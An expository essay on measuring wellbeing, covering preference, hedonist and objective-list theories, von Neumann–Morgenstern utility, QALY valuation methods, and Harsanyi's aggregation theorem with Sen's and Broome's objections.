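Few people defend the view that satisfying every preference makes a life better. Harsanyi gives a counterexample in which Ron has pneumonia and wants medicine B because he wrongly believes it is the best treatment. B would do nothing for him, but medicine A would help. One way to fix the view is to count what Ron would prefer if he knew the facts. Another is to count only what he wants for its own sake, which is to get well, and to treat his preference for B as a mistake about how to do that.

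Neither repair obviously helps with adaptive preferences, which people have adjusted to what they can get. Suppose a woman grew up where nobody teaches girls to read, and she has no wish to learn. If only her actual preferences count, being unable to read doesn't reduce her utility, and a government could raise total utility by lowering people's hopes. Perhaps she would want to read if she knew what reading was like, but she may not be able to know that without becoming a different sort of person. The economist Frank Hahn, in the volume that also contains Harsanyi's *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, points out that educated and uneducated people may disagree about whether educated tastes are worth having. If they do, the value of a school depends on whether people's preferences are measured before or after it is built.

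Sometimes the two sets of preferences agree. Hahn describes a model by Dixit and Norman in which the government orders a monopolist to cut its advertising slightly, and consumers end up better off by both their earlier tastes and their later ones. The two sets need not agree about schooling. Dismissing every preference that has adapted to circumstances would also be a mistake, because a runner who loses a leg and comes to love swimming has adapted too, and swimming surely does her good.

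Other hard cases concern preferences about other people. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit's knowing. If every preference counts, the recovery makes Parfit's life go better, which he finds implausible. He therefore considers a version of the theory that counts only preferences about one's own life. On this version, it is bad for the exile if the children fail because of how the exile raised them, but not if an avalanche kills one of them.

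Harsanyi doubts that the restriction is necessary, since sensible people give remote matters very low priority. But someone who has campaigned for forty years against a distant war may care more about ending it than about their own health. Harsanyi would leave such preferences out of the social total anyway, with good reason. If ten people want Bob to be happy and their preferences about him count, Bob's happiness enters the total eleven times, while a friendless person's enters once.

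Parfit also imagines someone who, knowing the alternatives, would most like to spend life secretly causing other people as much pain as possible. On the preference view, that life would be best for the sadist. Harsanyi excludes preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the social total. He argues that our moral commitments to others rest on goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help them hurt another. This answer is attractive, but if the sadist does benefit, the total no longer includes all wellbeing. Harsanyi also had no general test for which interests to exclude, and said that a satisfactory theory of legitimate interests would be a major step forward.

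### What one would want if fully informed

Harsanyi defines a person's true preferences as those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. He later called these informed preferences and ruled out compulsions, such as a neurotic's constant hand-washing.

The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a psychological test instead. In what he called cognitive psychotherapy, a person repeatedly and vividly pictures the consequences of satisfying a desire and of leaving it unsatisfied. Brandt counts the desire as rational if it survives. In his abstract for the collection *Preferences* (Fehige and Wessels, 1998), he lists seven ways a preference can be open to criticism, such as arising from a temporary mood, a generalisation from abnormal cases or a teacher's suggestion. Harsanyi objects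 that an addict's craving might survive the therapy. Brandt would then have to call it rational, even if the addict had thought the matter over and wanted to be rid of it.

The philosopher James Griffin raised a puzzle about informed desires. A man dislikes caviar but would love it if he trained his palate. If his informed desires determine what is good for him, it seems that he would benefit from eating caviar tonight, even though he would hate it. Harsanyi replies that the man's informed preference is for eating caviar *with a trained palate*, and that he has no such preference for eating it with an untrained one. Broome makes a similar correction. If you were calm, you might want a quiet cup of coffee, but in your actual state you need a stiff drink. So the question has to be what your ideal self would want for you as you are now.

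All these definitions assume that there is one set of preferences the person would have. Parfit gives a case in which there seem to be two. He can go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and whichever he does, he will be glad he did it. If his preference after choosing determines which evening is better, each is better than the other, which is a contradiction. Parfit suggests comparing the strength of the two preferences. If he would be only mildly glad about the party but very glad about the play, the play gives him the better evening. But this means comparing the gladness of two versions of himself, only one of whom will exist, which is not much easier than comparing two people.

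How someone becomes fully informed might also matter. A person who vividly imagines a monk's life and then a politician's may form a different preference than if they had imagined them in the reverse order, and neither order is the correct one. In another chapter of Fleurbaey and colleagues' collection, the economist Robert Sugden makes a related point, that it is an empirical question whether different people would all reach the same decision if they were fully informed, logical and calm, and that Harsanyi gives no reason to expect they would. The same doubt applies to different informed versions of one person. A cautious theorist could call one life better than another only if every informed version preferred it, but that would give only a partial ordering.

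Idealising preferences also gives up much of what attracted economists to them. Harsanyi concedes that nobody can directly observe informed preferences, and that we have to infer them from people's actual preferences and from what other knowledgeable people prefer.

### How strong a preference is

Even a complete ranking of lives does not show how much better one is than another. Strength of desire is an ambiguous measure of that difference. Harsanyi finds three meanings in the claim that one desire is stronger than another: the person feels it more intensely, acts on it when the two conflict, or would rather satisfy it. For example, Jack has decided to give up smoking but keeps lighting up. He may feel the desire to smoke more intensely, and he acts on it when a cigarette is in reach, but he would rather satisfy his desire to quit.

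How strongly people feel their preferences cannot provide the scale a utilitarian needs, because most preferences come with no feeling. Broome prefers a salary of £120,000 to one of £119,950, and £119,950 to £119,900, but has no time to experience these preferences. A theorem about choices between gambles offers another way to turn preferences into numbers.

Suppose we could measure how strong each desire is. Parfit describes a *summative* theory, which gives each satisfied desire a positive number and each unsatisfied one a negative number, in proportion to its strength, and adds them. He then imagines injecting you with an addictive drug. It gives no pleasure, but you will wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose, which he will always supply. Say that each morning's desire has strength 5 and your lasting wish not to be an addict has strength 100. After 20 mornings the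 gains equal the loss, and every later morning raises your total. The theory then implies that the injection made you better off, which is hard to believe.

Parfit also rejects the idea of ignoring desires that a person would prefer not to have. Someone in agony intensely wants it to stop and would much prefer not to have that desire, so the revised theory could not count the agony as bad. He instead counts only *global* preferences, which are about one's life as a whole or a large part of it. You would prefer a life without the addiction, so the theory counts that life as better for you.

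Global preferences also avoid another result of adding. Parfit compares fifty superb years with a life that is barely worth living but goes on indefinitely. If each dull day adds a little, enough of them will exceed any finite total. Hedonists who add up pleasure over time face the same problem. Kraut (2024) discusses J. M. E. McTaggart's claim that an oyster, if it lived long enough, would have more wellbeing than the best human life of normal length. Someone with global preferences can rank the fifty years higher, but the ranking doesn't measure how much better they are. The theory therefore avoids these results by giving up numerical amounts of wellbeing.

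### Lists of goods

An objective list theory holds that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. The goods usually include knowledge, friendship and achievement, and Parfit's examples also include being a good parent and awareness of beauty. His examples of bad things include deception, betrayal and loss of liberty. John Rawls imagined a man who wants only to count the blades of grass in various lawns, and Parfit supposes that the man knows he could do important work in applied mathematics instead. If he still prefers counting, the preference view implies that counting could be better for him, but a list theorist can deny this.

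People may agree about which things are good for us but disagree about why. Harsanyi adopted Parfit's list of goods, with additions, as a list of basic desires that nearly all people share. He thinks friendship is good for us because we want it, and that it would have no value in itself for solitary creatures who could not enjoy company. The philosopher Tim Scanlon thinks we want friendship because we understand that it is good.

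To get a number from a list, one has to score a life on each item and give each item a weight:

W = w₁ × knowledge + w₂ × friendship + w₃ × achievement

Suppose Ann scores 8, 2 and 6 on three goods, the second of which is friendship, and Bea scores 3, 6 and 6. With equal weights of 1, Ann has 16 and Bea 15. If friendship counts double, Ann has 18 and Bea 21. The list does not include weights, and without them it can rank two lives only when one has at least as much of every good as the other. Harsanyi makes this objection to Scanlon's theory, which gives no way to decide which of two assortments of goods is more valuable. The scores are also a problem because friendship has no unit, and doubling everyone's friendship score has the same effect as doubling its weight.

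If the weights come from each person's own preferences, those preferences determine the whole ranking, and the list only restricts what they can be about. Otherwise someone has to argue that a certain amount of knowledge is worth a certain amount of friendship for everybody, or at least for people of a certain kind. Harsanyi doubts that anyone could. He describes Peter, who could become a good mathematician or a good historian and chooses history because it interests him more. An observer might say that Peter has misjudged his abilities or his chances of a job. But if the observer says that mathematics is intrinsically more valuable, Harsanyi cannot see what argument would show that Peter should have followed that standard.

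Adding up the goods in a life may also be the wrong way to combine them. According to Sugden, Griffin compared a good life to a cake, which needs a good mix of the right ingredients. Parfit suggests that knowledge has no value for someone who takes no pleasure in it, and that many pleasures have no value without a worthwhile object. On that view, multiplication represents the combined value better than addition. If knowledge is rated 4 and enjoyment 5, their combined value is 20, but if enjoyment is 0, the combined value is also 0.

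### One life under three definitions

If Nozick's deceived artist stays cheerful until she dies, a hedonist adds up her pleasure and concludes that she had an excellent life. A preference theorist's judgment depends on what she wanted. If she wanted real love and honest admiration, her life was much worse than she believed, because she got neither. If she cared only about how things felt, it was as good as she thought. A list theorist holds that the lack of real love makes her life worse whatever she wanted, but may still credit her with an achievement, since her paintings could be good even though the critics sneer at them.

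The definitions also differ in what they need before they yield a quantity.

| Definition | Complete ordering of lives | Interval scale | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | If all pleasures and pains are comparable | If there are facts about how intensity trades off against duration | A neutral feeling |
| Summed preferences | If the strengths of all desires are comparable | If strengths have a unit | Satisfied and unsatisfied desires balance |
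| Global preferences | If the person has a settled preference between any two lives | Not from the ranking alone | Not from the ranking alone |
| Objective list | Only with weights | If each good also has a unit | If goods and bads can cancel out |

For global preferences, a natural zero would be a life that the person ranks equal to never having existed. People can say which life they would rank there, but no one ever chooses between living a life and never having existed, so their behaviour cannot confirm what they say.

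## Utility derived from choices between gambles

Ranking two lives does not show how much better one is than the other. Many economists of the 1930s accepted this limit because they could explain what people buy without measuring utility. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive numerical utilities from people's preferences between gambles. These utilities form an interval scale, though they may not measure wellbeing. When the population is fixed, a utilitarian needs an interval scale and also a unit common to everyone, which this method does not provide.

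### From amounts to rankings

Economists took the word "utility" from Bentham. According to Broome's *‘Utility’* (1999), W. S. Jevons quoted Bentham's definition in the 1870s and said it perfectly expressed the term's meaning in economics. Jevons understood utility as happiness, and Harsanyi credits him with one of the first clear distinctions between total utility and marginal utility, the utility that a little more of a good would add. On this view, a third slice of bread adds a certain amount of happiness, but less than the second.

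Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value*, thought Pareto's most important achievement was to show why nobody could establish amounts of utility from behaviour. Behaviour shows only the order of a person's preferences. If five baskets of shopping have utilities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the squares of those numbers (1, 4, 9, 16 and 25) describe the person's choices equally well.

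Hicks and Allen replaced marginal utility with the marginal rate of substitution, the quantity of one good that would exactly compensate someone for losing a little of another. Suppose Ann would need three slices of bread to make up for losing a slice of cheese. In the older theory, cheese has three times the marginal utility of bread for her. Squaring her utility function changes both marginal utilities, but for small changes it multiplies them by the same factor, so the ratio is still three. If a slice of cheese costs less than three slices of bread, Ann does better by buying more cheese and less bread, and we can work this out without knowing how happy either makes her.

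Hicks, who wrote the first part of the paper, was glad to free the economic theory of the state from "the shackles of utilitarianism". He also expected the new logic of preference to help with the theory of risk, where economists later reintroduced numerical utility.

### The axioms and the theorem

A gamble, which economists call a lottery, assigns a probability to each of several outcomes. The expression pL + (1 − p)N denotes the gamble that yields L with probability p and N otherwise. L ≽ M means that a person prefers L to M or is indifferent between them, L ≻ M means that the person prefers L, and L ~ M means that the person is indifferent. A common modern version of the theorem has four axioms.

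- *Completeness*: for any L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L.
- *Transitivity*: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- *Continuity*: if L ≻ M ≻ N, there is a probability p between 0 and 1 such that M ~ pL + (1 − p)N.
- *Independence*: for any N and any p above 0, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N.

Some philosophers reject completeness even for a single person's preferences. Continuity rules out any outcome so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking. Suppose L is £2, M is £1 and N is death. Continuity then requires Ann to accept some tiny risk of death for an extra pound. People do take such risks, reckless as they sound, when they cross a busy road to save a pound.

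Deriving utility from choices between gambles depends mainly on the independence axiom. Suppose Ann prefers tea to coffee. Under this axiom, she must also prefer a coin toss between tea and water to one between coffee and water. The water seems irrelevant to the comparison, because she gets it only when she gets neither tea nor coffee.

A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving a number to each outcome, such that

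L ≽ M if and only if Σ pᵢu(xᵢ) ≥ Σ qᵢu(xᵢ)

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that L and M give to outcome xᵢ. Each sum is an expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Another function v represents the same preferences in this way if and only if v = au + b for some positive number a and some number b. In other words, the preferences fix everything except the unit and the zero.

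The theorem does not require anyone to calculate utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes two readings of expected utility theory. The first starts with utilities and treats the theory as a rule about what to prefer, while the second starts with preferences and derives utilities from them. On the second reading, someone whose preferences fit the axioms has a utility function, even if they have never heard of expected utility.

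Many people's preferences violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The economist Maurice Allais described an example in 1953. Given a choice between £1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of £5 million, an 89% chance of £1 million and a 1% chance of nothing, many people take the certain million. But they also prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million. If u(0) = 0, the first preference implies that 0.11 × u(1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u(5 million), and the second implies that it is less, so no utility function can represent both. A defender of the axioms can call this a mistake and ask people to reconsider, but those who keep both preferences have no von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities for these sums.

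### A utility function for three evenings

Suppose Ann's preferences satisfy the axioms, and that she would rather go to a concert than have dinner with a friend, and would rather have dinner than stay in and do the ironing.

The unit and the zero are free, so start by giving the concert a utility of 1 and the ironing 0. Then offer her a choice between dinner for certain and a gamble with probability p of the concert and otherwise the ironing. The expected utility of the gamble is

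p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

She takes the gamble if p is 0.9 and the dinner if p is 0.3. Continuity guarantees that she is indifferent at some probability, and we can find it by moving p up and down until her choice switches. If that probability is 0.6, dinner has the same expected utility as the gamble, so its utility is 0.6.

We can use these numbers to predict choices that Ann has not yet made. An even chance of the concert or dinner has an expected utility of 0.8, so she should prefer it to a 75% chance of the concert and a 25% chance of the ironing, which has 0.75. A fourth outcome allows a more exact test. Suppose she is indifferent between watching television and a gamble with a 30% chance of the concert and a 70% chance of the ironing. Television then has a utility of 0.3, and the axioms require her to be indifferent between television and an even chance of dinner or the ironing, because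 half of 0.6 is also 0.3.

We could have set the concert at 100 and the ironing at 20, which would put dinner at 68. As on any interval scale, the ratio between the steps stays the same, so the step from ironing to dinner is still one and a half times the step from dinner to the concert.

The procedure works only if Ann believes the probabilities she is told. Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, describes a valley where a river is about to burst its banks on one side or the other. The flood will ruin half the farmers and make the rest rich by reducing their competition. Engineering works would keep everyone modestly prosperous. Each farmer is optimistic that the river will flood the other side, so they all prefer not to build the works, although Broome stipulates that building them would be better.

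Suppose the farmers give ruin a utility of 0, riches 1 and modest prosperity 0.7, and each believes there is an 80% chance of being spared. They all vote against the works, because going without them has an expected utility of 0.8, which is greater than the 0.7 from modest prosperity. An economist who assumed that they put the chance at 50% would wrongly conclude that modest prosperity had a utility below 0.5.

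Preferences can also rest on mistakes, like Ron's preference for a medicine that would not help him. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves avoids this problem by applying the axioms to what is better for a person instead of what the person prefers. The mathematics stays the same, and the resulting numbers always rank a better outcome above a worse one, but this does not show that they measure how much better it is.

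### Whether the numbers measure wellbeing

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow, in a passage that Broome quotes, denied that the theorem gives the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale any special ethical significance. He wrote that we could square all the utilities and describe the same person as maximising the expected value of the square root of the new numbers.

| | Utility | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| Concert | 1 | 1 |
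| Dinner | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Ironing | 0 | 0 |

An even chance of the concert or the ironing has an expected utility of 0.5, which is less than dinner's 0.6, so Ann prefers dinner. If we use the squared numbers and take their square roots before averaging, we get the same values and the same choice. Both methods give the same choice between any gambles. But the step from ironing to dinner is larger than the step from dinner to the concert in the first column, and smaller in the second. Suppose Ann has to iron and Bob, who is just like her, is having dinner. An official who can move only one of them up a step should help Ann according to the first column and Bob according to the second.

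Arrow accepted that the unsquared scale is more convenient because it simplifies the rule for choosing between gambles. But he saw no reason why that convenience should determine how to divide a country's income, particularly when no gamble is involved. If it did, the distribution would depend on "the tastes of individuals for gambling".

The disputed premise is that a person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility u is related to their wellbeing w by

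u = aw + b

with a positive. Broome calls this Bernoulli's hypothesis. It implies that risk to a person's wellbeing is neither good nor bad for them in itself, so that one unit of good for certain is exactly as good as an even chance of two units or none. Broome imagines that the goodness of someone's day is the number of hours they spend thinking about deep problems in philosophy. The hypothesis then implies that an hour for certain is no better than a coin toss between two hours and none. He finds this unattractive, since the safe option may well be better.

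Suppose that Carl prefers the certain hour, and that his preferences between gambles fit a utility equal to the square root of the number of hours. His utility is then 0 for no hours, 1 for one hour and about 1.41 for two. The coin toss has an expected utility of about 0.71, so he turns it down. The second hour may do him less good than the first, while he is neutral about risk to his wellbeing, or both hours may do him equal good, but risk is bad for him. Both explanations predict the same choices between every pair of gambles, so we can't find out which is right by offering him more gambles.

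The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli seems to have made this assumption in 1738, when he discussed the St Petersburg paradox, in which a coin-tossing game has an infinite expected payout, yet nobody would pay very much to play. Bernoulli showed that $100 for certain can be better than an even chance of $200 or nothing, because the value of money to someone need not be proportional to the amount. He could easily have added that a guaranteed amount of *wellbeing* can be better than a gamble with the same average, but according to Broome nobody seems to have taken that step for two centuries. Broome thinks this omission is why expected utility theory fell into disrepute among economists before von Neumann and Morgenstern revived it. Their axioms do not need Bernoulli's assumption, though they did not make that clear.

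Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, make the more basic objection that the numbers need not describe anything in a person's mind. One can represent a cash machine as a tireless bank teller, but that doesn't make it one. In their main example, a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes all the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger, yet he still prefers the acts that keep her safe. The representation theorem assigns him his old utilities, which no longer match what he wants.

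One could reply that such a state of mind is impossible, because someone who wanted Adler to be in danger would prefer to endanger her. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this relies on a psychological assumption that is not part of the theorem. They also think the assumption is too strong. People often act against what they know to be best for them, and many would leave a room rather than brush a cockroach off the desk, even if they know it is harmless. Meacham and Weisberg would rather treat utility as a notion from everyday psychology that needs empirical study, which seems right for anyone who wants utilities to explain behaviour. A utilitarian who cares about what is good for Holmes has the further problem that his desires and preferences may both be poor guides to it.

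### One word with two meanings

Harsanyi defended Bernoulli's hypothesis in 1975. He granted that economists estimate von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities from choices under risk, but held that the main purpose of these utilities is to indicate how much "subjective importance" a person attaches to various goals, rather than to express the person's attitude to risk. He argued that this gives them a legitimate place in ethics.

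Broome thinks Harsanyi confused two meanings of "utility". In decision theory, a person's utilities are numbers assigned to outcomes so that the person prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility. People are therefore neutral about risk to their utility by definition. But economists also use "utility" to mean a person's good, and anyone who switches between the meanings without noticing will wrongly infer that people must be neutral about risk to their good. When Harsanyi compares the utility he would get from a new car with the utility a friend would get from a new sailboat, he is plainly talking about benefit. In 1992, however, he wrote that modern economists treat utility functions merely as a convenient representation of preferences.

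Broome first complained about this use of the word in 1991, and *Utility* (1991), by the economist Amartya Sen, comments on the terminology. Sen had already argued about it with Harsanyi in the 1970s, in exchanges that Greaves quotes. He agreed that von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers matter for predicting choices under uncertainty, but saw no obligation to use them whenever one talks about welfare. He imagined one character asking what else welfare numbers could stand for, and another answering that they reflect his views of "the welfare levels and gaps", which he reaches by introspection. Harsanyi replied that Sen would still use von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers to evaluate policies while refusing to call them welfare, which Harsanyi called a "camouflage operation".

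The ambiguity could lead someone to believe Bernoulli's hypothesis for a bad reason, but the hypothesis might still be true, and Broome himself sets out a better argument for it. Suppose dinner for certain is better for Ann than an even chance of the concert or the ironing. The concert would be better for her than dinner, and the ironing would be worse. Since the gamble is worse overall, the possible loss must count for more than the possible gain. If one quantity of wellbeing is greater than another exactly when it counts for more in such weighings, the step down from dinner to the ironing is larger than the step up to the concert. Repeating this for many gambles gives the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale.

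Broome thinks this argument is weak by itself, since the gamble might be worse simply because risk is bad. Harsanyi's theorem on social choice strengthens the argument, because under the theorem's conditions the same numbers also determine how one person's gains weigh against another's losses.

Greaves defends Harsanyi differently, calling his dispute with Sen "a semantic storm in a teacup". She suggests that before decision theory, words like "wellbeing" did not refer to a single quantity. People knew what it meant for one outcome to be better for someone than another, but several ways of measuring the differences were equally faithful to what they meant. If so, Harsanyi gave a vague word a precise meaning and then asked whether utilitarianism was true in that sense. He did not confuse his utilities with a quantity that everyone already understood.

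Something similar happened with temperature. Mercury and alcohol thermometers that agree at the freezing and boiling points of water disagree slightly in between. Before there was a theory of heat, nobody could say which was right. If Greaves is right that "wellbeing" was indeterminate, Bentham's instruction to maximise the total had no definite meaning in cases where the possible scales rank the options differently. Harsanyi's definition gives it a definite meaning, but so would a definition based on something other than risk.

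### Valuing states of health

Utility can also be measured using time instead of gambles. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin derived amounts of pleasure by asking how long a mild experience must last to match a short, intense one. Health economists use both methods, often to value the same condition.

They need such values because a health service has to compare very different treatments. Broome gives the example of hip replacements, which make lives better, and heart replacements, which make them longer. Such treatments are usually compared in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as 1, death counts as 0, and a year in some other condition counts as a fraction between them, or as less than 0 if it is worse than death. Multiplying this value by the number of years gives the total.

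Suppose Dora has constant back pain and ten years left to live. In the *time trade-off*, an interviewer asks her how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with the pain. If she says seven, her condition has a value of 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7. In the *standard gamble*, she chooses between ten years with the pain and a treatment that gives her ten healthy years if it works but kills her immediately if it fails. The interviewer varies the chance of success until she is indifferent between the two. If that happens at 84%, her condition has a value of 0.84. This is the same procedure that gave Ann's dinner a utility of 0.6.

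Researchers who put both questions to the same people have often found that the standard gamble gives the higher value. The answers need not be inconsistent. Suppose Dora's utility for t healthy years is the square root of t, and that ten years in pain are worth seven healthy years to her. The time trade-off then gives 0.7. In the standard gamble she is indifferent when

p × √10 = √7

so p is about 0.84. She has obeyed every axiom and revealed two values for one condition.

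The gap matters for policy. Curing Dora's pain for ten years gains 3 QALYs if a year with the pain is worth 0.7, the time trade-off value, but only 1.6 if it is worth 0.84, the standard gamble value. If the same money would give someone else two more healthy years, the health service should cure Dora according to the time trade-off, but extend the other person's life according to the standard gamble.

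Defenders of Bernoulli's hypothesis would say that the standard gamble gives the right ratio of wellbeing. On their view, the tenth healthy year adds less to Dora's wellbeing than the first, so seven years contain more than 70% of the wellbeing in ten. Their opponents agree with them about everything Dora would choose, but can say that every healthy year is equally good for her, so 0.7 is the right ratio, and that she asks for better odds because she dislikes risking her life.

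Real answers are harder to interpret because they may also contain mistakes. Someone who gives little thought to the distant future readily trades away their last years, which lowers the time trade-off value. Putting too much weight on certainty leads people to refuse even favourable gambles, which raises the value from the standard gamble.

The QALY formula fits Dora badly whichever number the service uses. If her utility for a period in some condition were the number of years times a fixed fraction f, she would judge ten years in pain equal to 10f healthy years in the time trade-off, and the standard gamble would give p = f, so both methods would give the same fraction. When the answers differ and neither contains a mistake, multiplying by years cannot reproduce the person's preferences between gambles. A health service could still use the formula on the grounds that each year of life should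 count equally, but that would be a judgement about what is good, and the service would need to argue for it separately.

A health service also adds QALYs across patients, setting death at 0 and a healthy year at 1 for everybody. But the theorem allows the zero and the unit to be chosen separately for each person, so it gives no reason to think that the difference between 0 and 1 represents as much wellbeing for Dora as for another patient.

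## Adding the utilities of different people

Suppose a council must choose between policies X and Y, which give Ann and Ben these utilities:

| | Ann | Ben | Total | Total with Ben's numbers doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Y | 6 | 5 | 11 | 16 |

X has the higher total, 12 to 11. But Ben's preferences between gambles don't fix the unit of his utility scale, so 4 and 10 represent those preferences just as well as 2 and 5. With those numbers, Y has the higher total, 16 to 14.

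In moving from X to Y, Ann loses 4 of her units and Ben gains 3 of his. If one of Ben's units is worth k of Ann's, the total changes by 3k - 4 of Ann's units, so Y has the greater total if k is above 4/3 and X does if k is below it. To know which is greater, the council has to make an interpersonal comparison, a judgement about whether one person's gain is larger than another's loss.

In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins denied that science could settle such questions. He thought that because nobody can look into another person's mind, anyone who says Ben's gain is larger than Ann's loss is making a value judgement. Many economists agreed and relied instead on the Pareto principle, which cannot rank X and Y because Ann prefers X and Ben prefers Y.

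Some comparisons are nevertheless hard to doubt. Greaves and Lederman (2017), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, say that any theory of wellbeing must make sense of two facts. Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave, and the difference between them was greater than the difference an extra scoop of ice cream makes to a child. They explain that the first fact concerns levels of wellbeing and the second concerns units. A utilitarian choosing for a fixed population needs to compare only units. But people who are certain that Victoria was better off than the slave may have no idea whether k is 1.2 or 1.5.

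### What each kind of comparison permits

In 1970 Amartya Sen proposed a way to study the problem without first deciding whether Robbins was right. As Fleurbaey and colleagues explain, Sen grouped sets of utility numbers that contain the same usable information, and required a rule for ranking outcomes to give the same ranking for every set in a group. Researchers can then work out which rules meet this requirement when the numbers contain more or less usable information.

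Kenneth Arrow had already dealt with the case with no comparisons between people. His 1951 theorem covers rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more outcomes into a complete ordering for society. He required that society rank one outcome above another if everybody prefers it, and that society's ranking of two outcomes depend only on how people rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives). Arrow proved that only a dictatorship, where society always shares one particular person's strict preferences, meets both conditions.

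Majority voting, for instance, can fail to produce an ordering. Suppose Ann ranks three policies P, Q, R, Ben ranks them Q, R, P, and Cara ranks them R, P, Q. Two of the three prefer P to Q, two prefer Q to R, and two prefer R to P, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

Giving each person their own interval scale doesn't avoid Arrow's problem. Suppose Ann's numbers for X and Y are 10 and 6. Changing the unit and zero of her scale can turn them into 100 and 1, or any other two numbers in the same order. So if only the numbers for X and Y may affect how X and Y are ranked, the only usable information from Ann is which one she prefers.

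*Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the possibilities for engineers who design systems such as power grids. The table restates the paper's results in terms of utility. It assumes Arrow's conditions and that tiny changes in utility never change the ranking abruptly.

| What one can compare | Changes to the numbers that must not matter | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
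| Nothing between people | A separate multiplier and constant for each person | Dictatorship |
| Gains and losses | A shared multiplier, separate constants | Weighted sums |
| Levels | Any order-preserving change, the same for all | Rules that look at one position, such as the worst-off |
| Levels, gains and losses | A shared multiplier and a shared constant | The average, adjusted for inequality |

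If the council can tell only who is worse off than whom, it might choose Y, where the worst-off person has 5 instead of 2. The rule for levels also requires that it not matter which person is which. If the council can compare gains and losses, it must use a weighted sum, with equal weights if it treats Ann and Ben alike. So a common unit leads to utilitarianism, but this result assumes that such a unit exists.

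The council can avoid needing a common unit if independence is weakened to allow a benchmark, such as what happens if the council does nothing. It can then multiply people's gains over the benchmark, a rule from John Nash's work on bargaining. If doing nothing gives Ann and Ben 0 each, X scores 10 × 2 = 20 and Y scores 6 × 5 = 30. Doubling Ben's numbers doubles both scores, so Y still wins and the council doesn't need to know k. But the council has to justify its choice of benchmark, because the choice can change the result. If Ann would have had 5 anyway, she gains 5 from X and 1 from Y, so X wins by 10 to 5.

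### Harsanyi's theorem

None of this gives a reason to add rather than multiply. In 1955 Harsanyi offered one by considering gambles. He stated his theorem in terms of preferences, but Broome restates it in terms of what is better for people, with these premises:

- What is better for each person satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
- What is better overall also satisfies them.
- If two prospects are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall. If one is better for somebody and at least as good for everybody, it is better overall.

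A prospect is a gamble or a certain outcome. Harsanyi proved that, under these premises, one can choose von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities for each person so that the sum of everyone's utilities ranks prospects by how good they are overall.

The idea of the proof is fairly simple. Because overall betterness satisfies the axioms, it has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function of its own, V. Prospects that are equally good for everyone have the same V, so V depends only on the utilities that people get, as Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, notes. Now toss a coin between X and Y. The toss has an expected utility of 8 for Ann and 3.5 for Ben, and its overall value must be the average of the values of X and Y:

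V(8, 3.5) = ½V(10, 2) + ½V(6, 5).

Multiplying the two utilities fails this test, because 8 × 3.5 is 28 while the average of 20 and 30 is 25. The same must hold for every pair of prospects and every probability, and only functions of this form pass:

V = a × (Ann's utility) + b × (Ben's utility) + c.

The third premise makes a and b positive. We can then change the units by multiplying Ann's numbers by a and Ben's by b, which leaves a plain sum.

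The ratio b/a is the number k from the start of this section, and the theorem holds whether k is 1 or 2. Someone who already knew which prospects were better overall could calculate k, provided that some choice affects only Ann and another affects only Ben. But the council wanted the utilities in order to find out which prospects were better overall.

People have rejected all but the first premise for good reasons, although each looks reasonable. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to applying expected utility theory to overall betterness. Suppose Ann and Ben both need a kidney, only one is available, and giving it to either would be equally good. The axioms then imply that tossing a coin to decide is exactly as good as giving it to Ann, but many people think the toss is better because it gives Ben a fair chance.

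The third premise is a problem if it refers to preferences. Broome proves that preferences can meet all Harsanyi's conditions only if everyone assigns the same probability to every event. The farmers in the flooded valley assigned different probabilities, and a council that deferred to their unanimous preference would have left them unprotected. Broome's restatement in terms of betterness avoids this problem if it uses one set of probabilities for everyone.

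### Whether the sum is a sum of wellbeing

Sen objected that Harsanyi had not shown that anyone should add up *wellbeing*. Suppose k is 1, and a third policy, Z, gives Ann a utility of 7 and Ben 6. Total utility is then 13 under Z and 12 under X. Now suppose each person's wellbeing is the square of their von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Total wellbeing is then 100 + 4 = 104 under X and 49 + 36 = 85 under Z, so a utilitarian should choose X. Z still ranks first under Harsanyi's premises. The rule they support adds up the square roots of each person's wellbeing, which is a version of the priority view.

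The premises concern only which prospects are better than others, so they cannot exclude this possibility. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), Sen called the theorem "primarily a representation theorem", meaning that the sum is one convenient way of writing the ranking. The economist John Weymark later formalized the objection. Fleurbaey and Mongin add that economists who already disliked utilitarianism tended to accept Sen's criticism without examining it, while those who worked with utilitarian sums made little effort to answer it.

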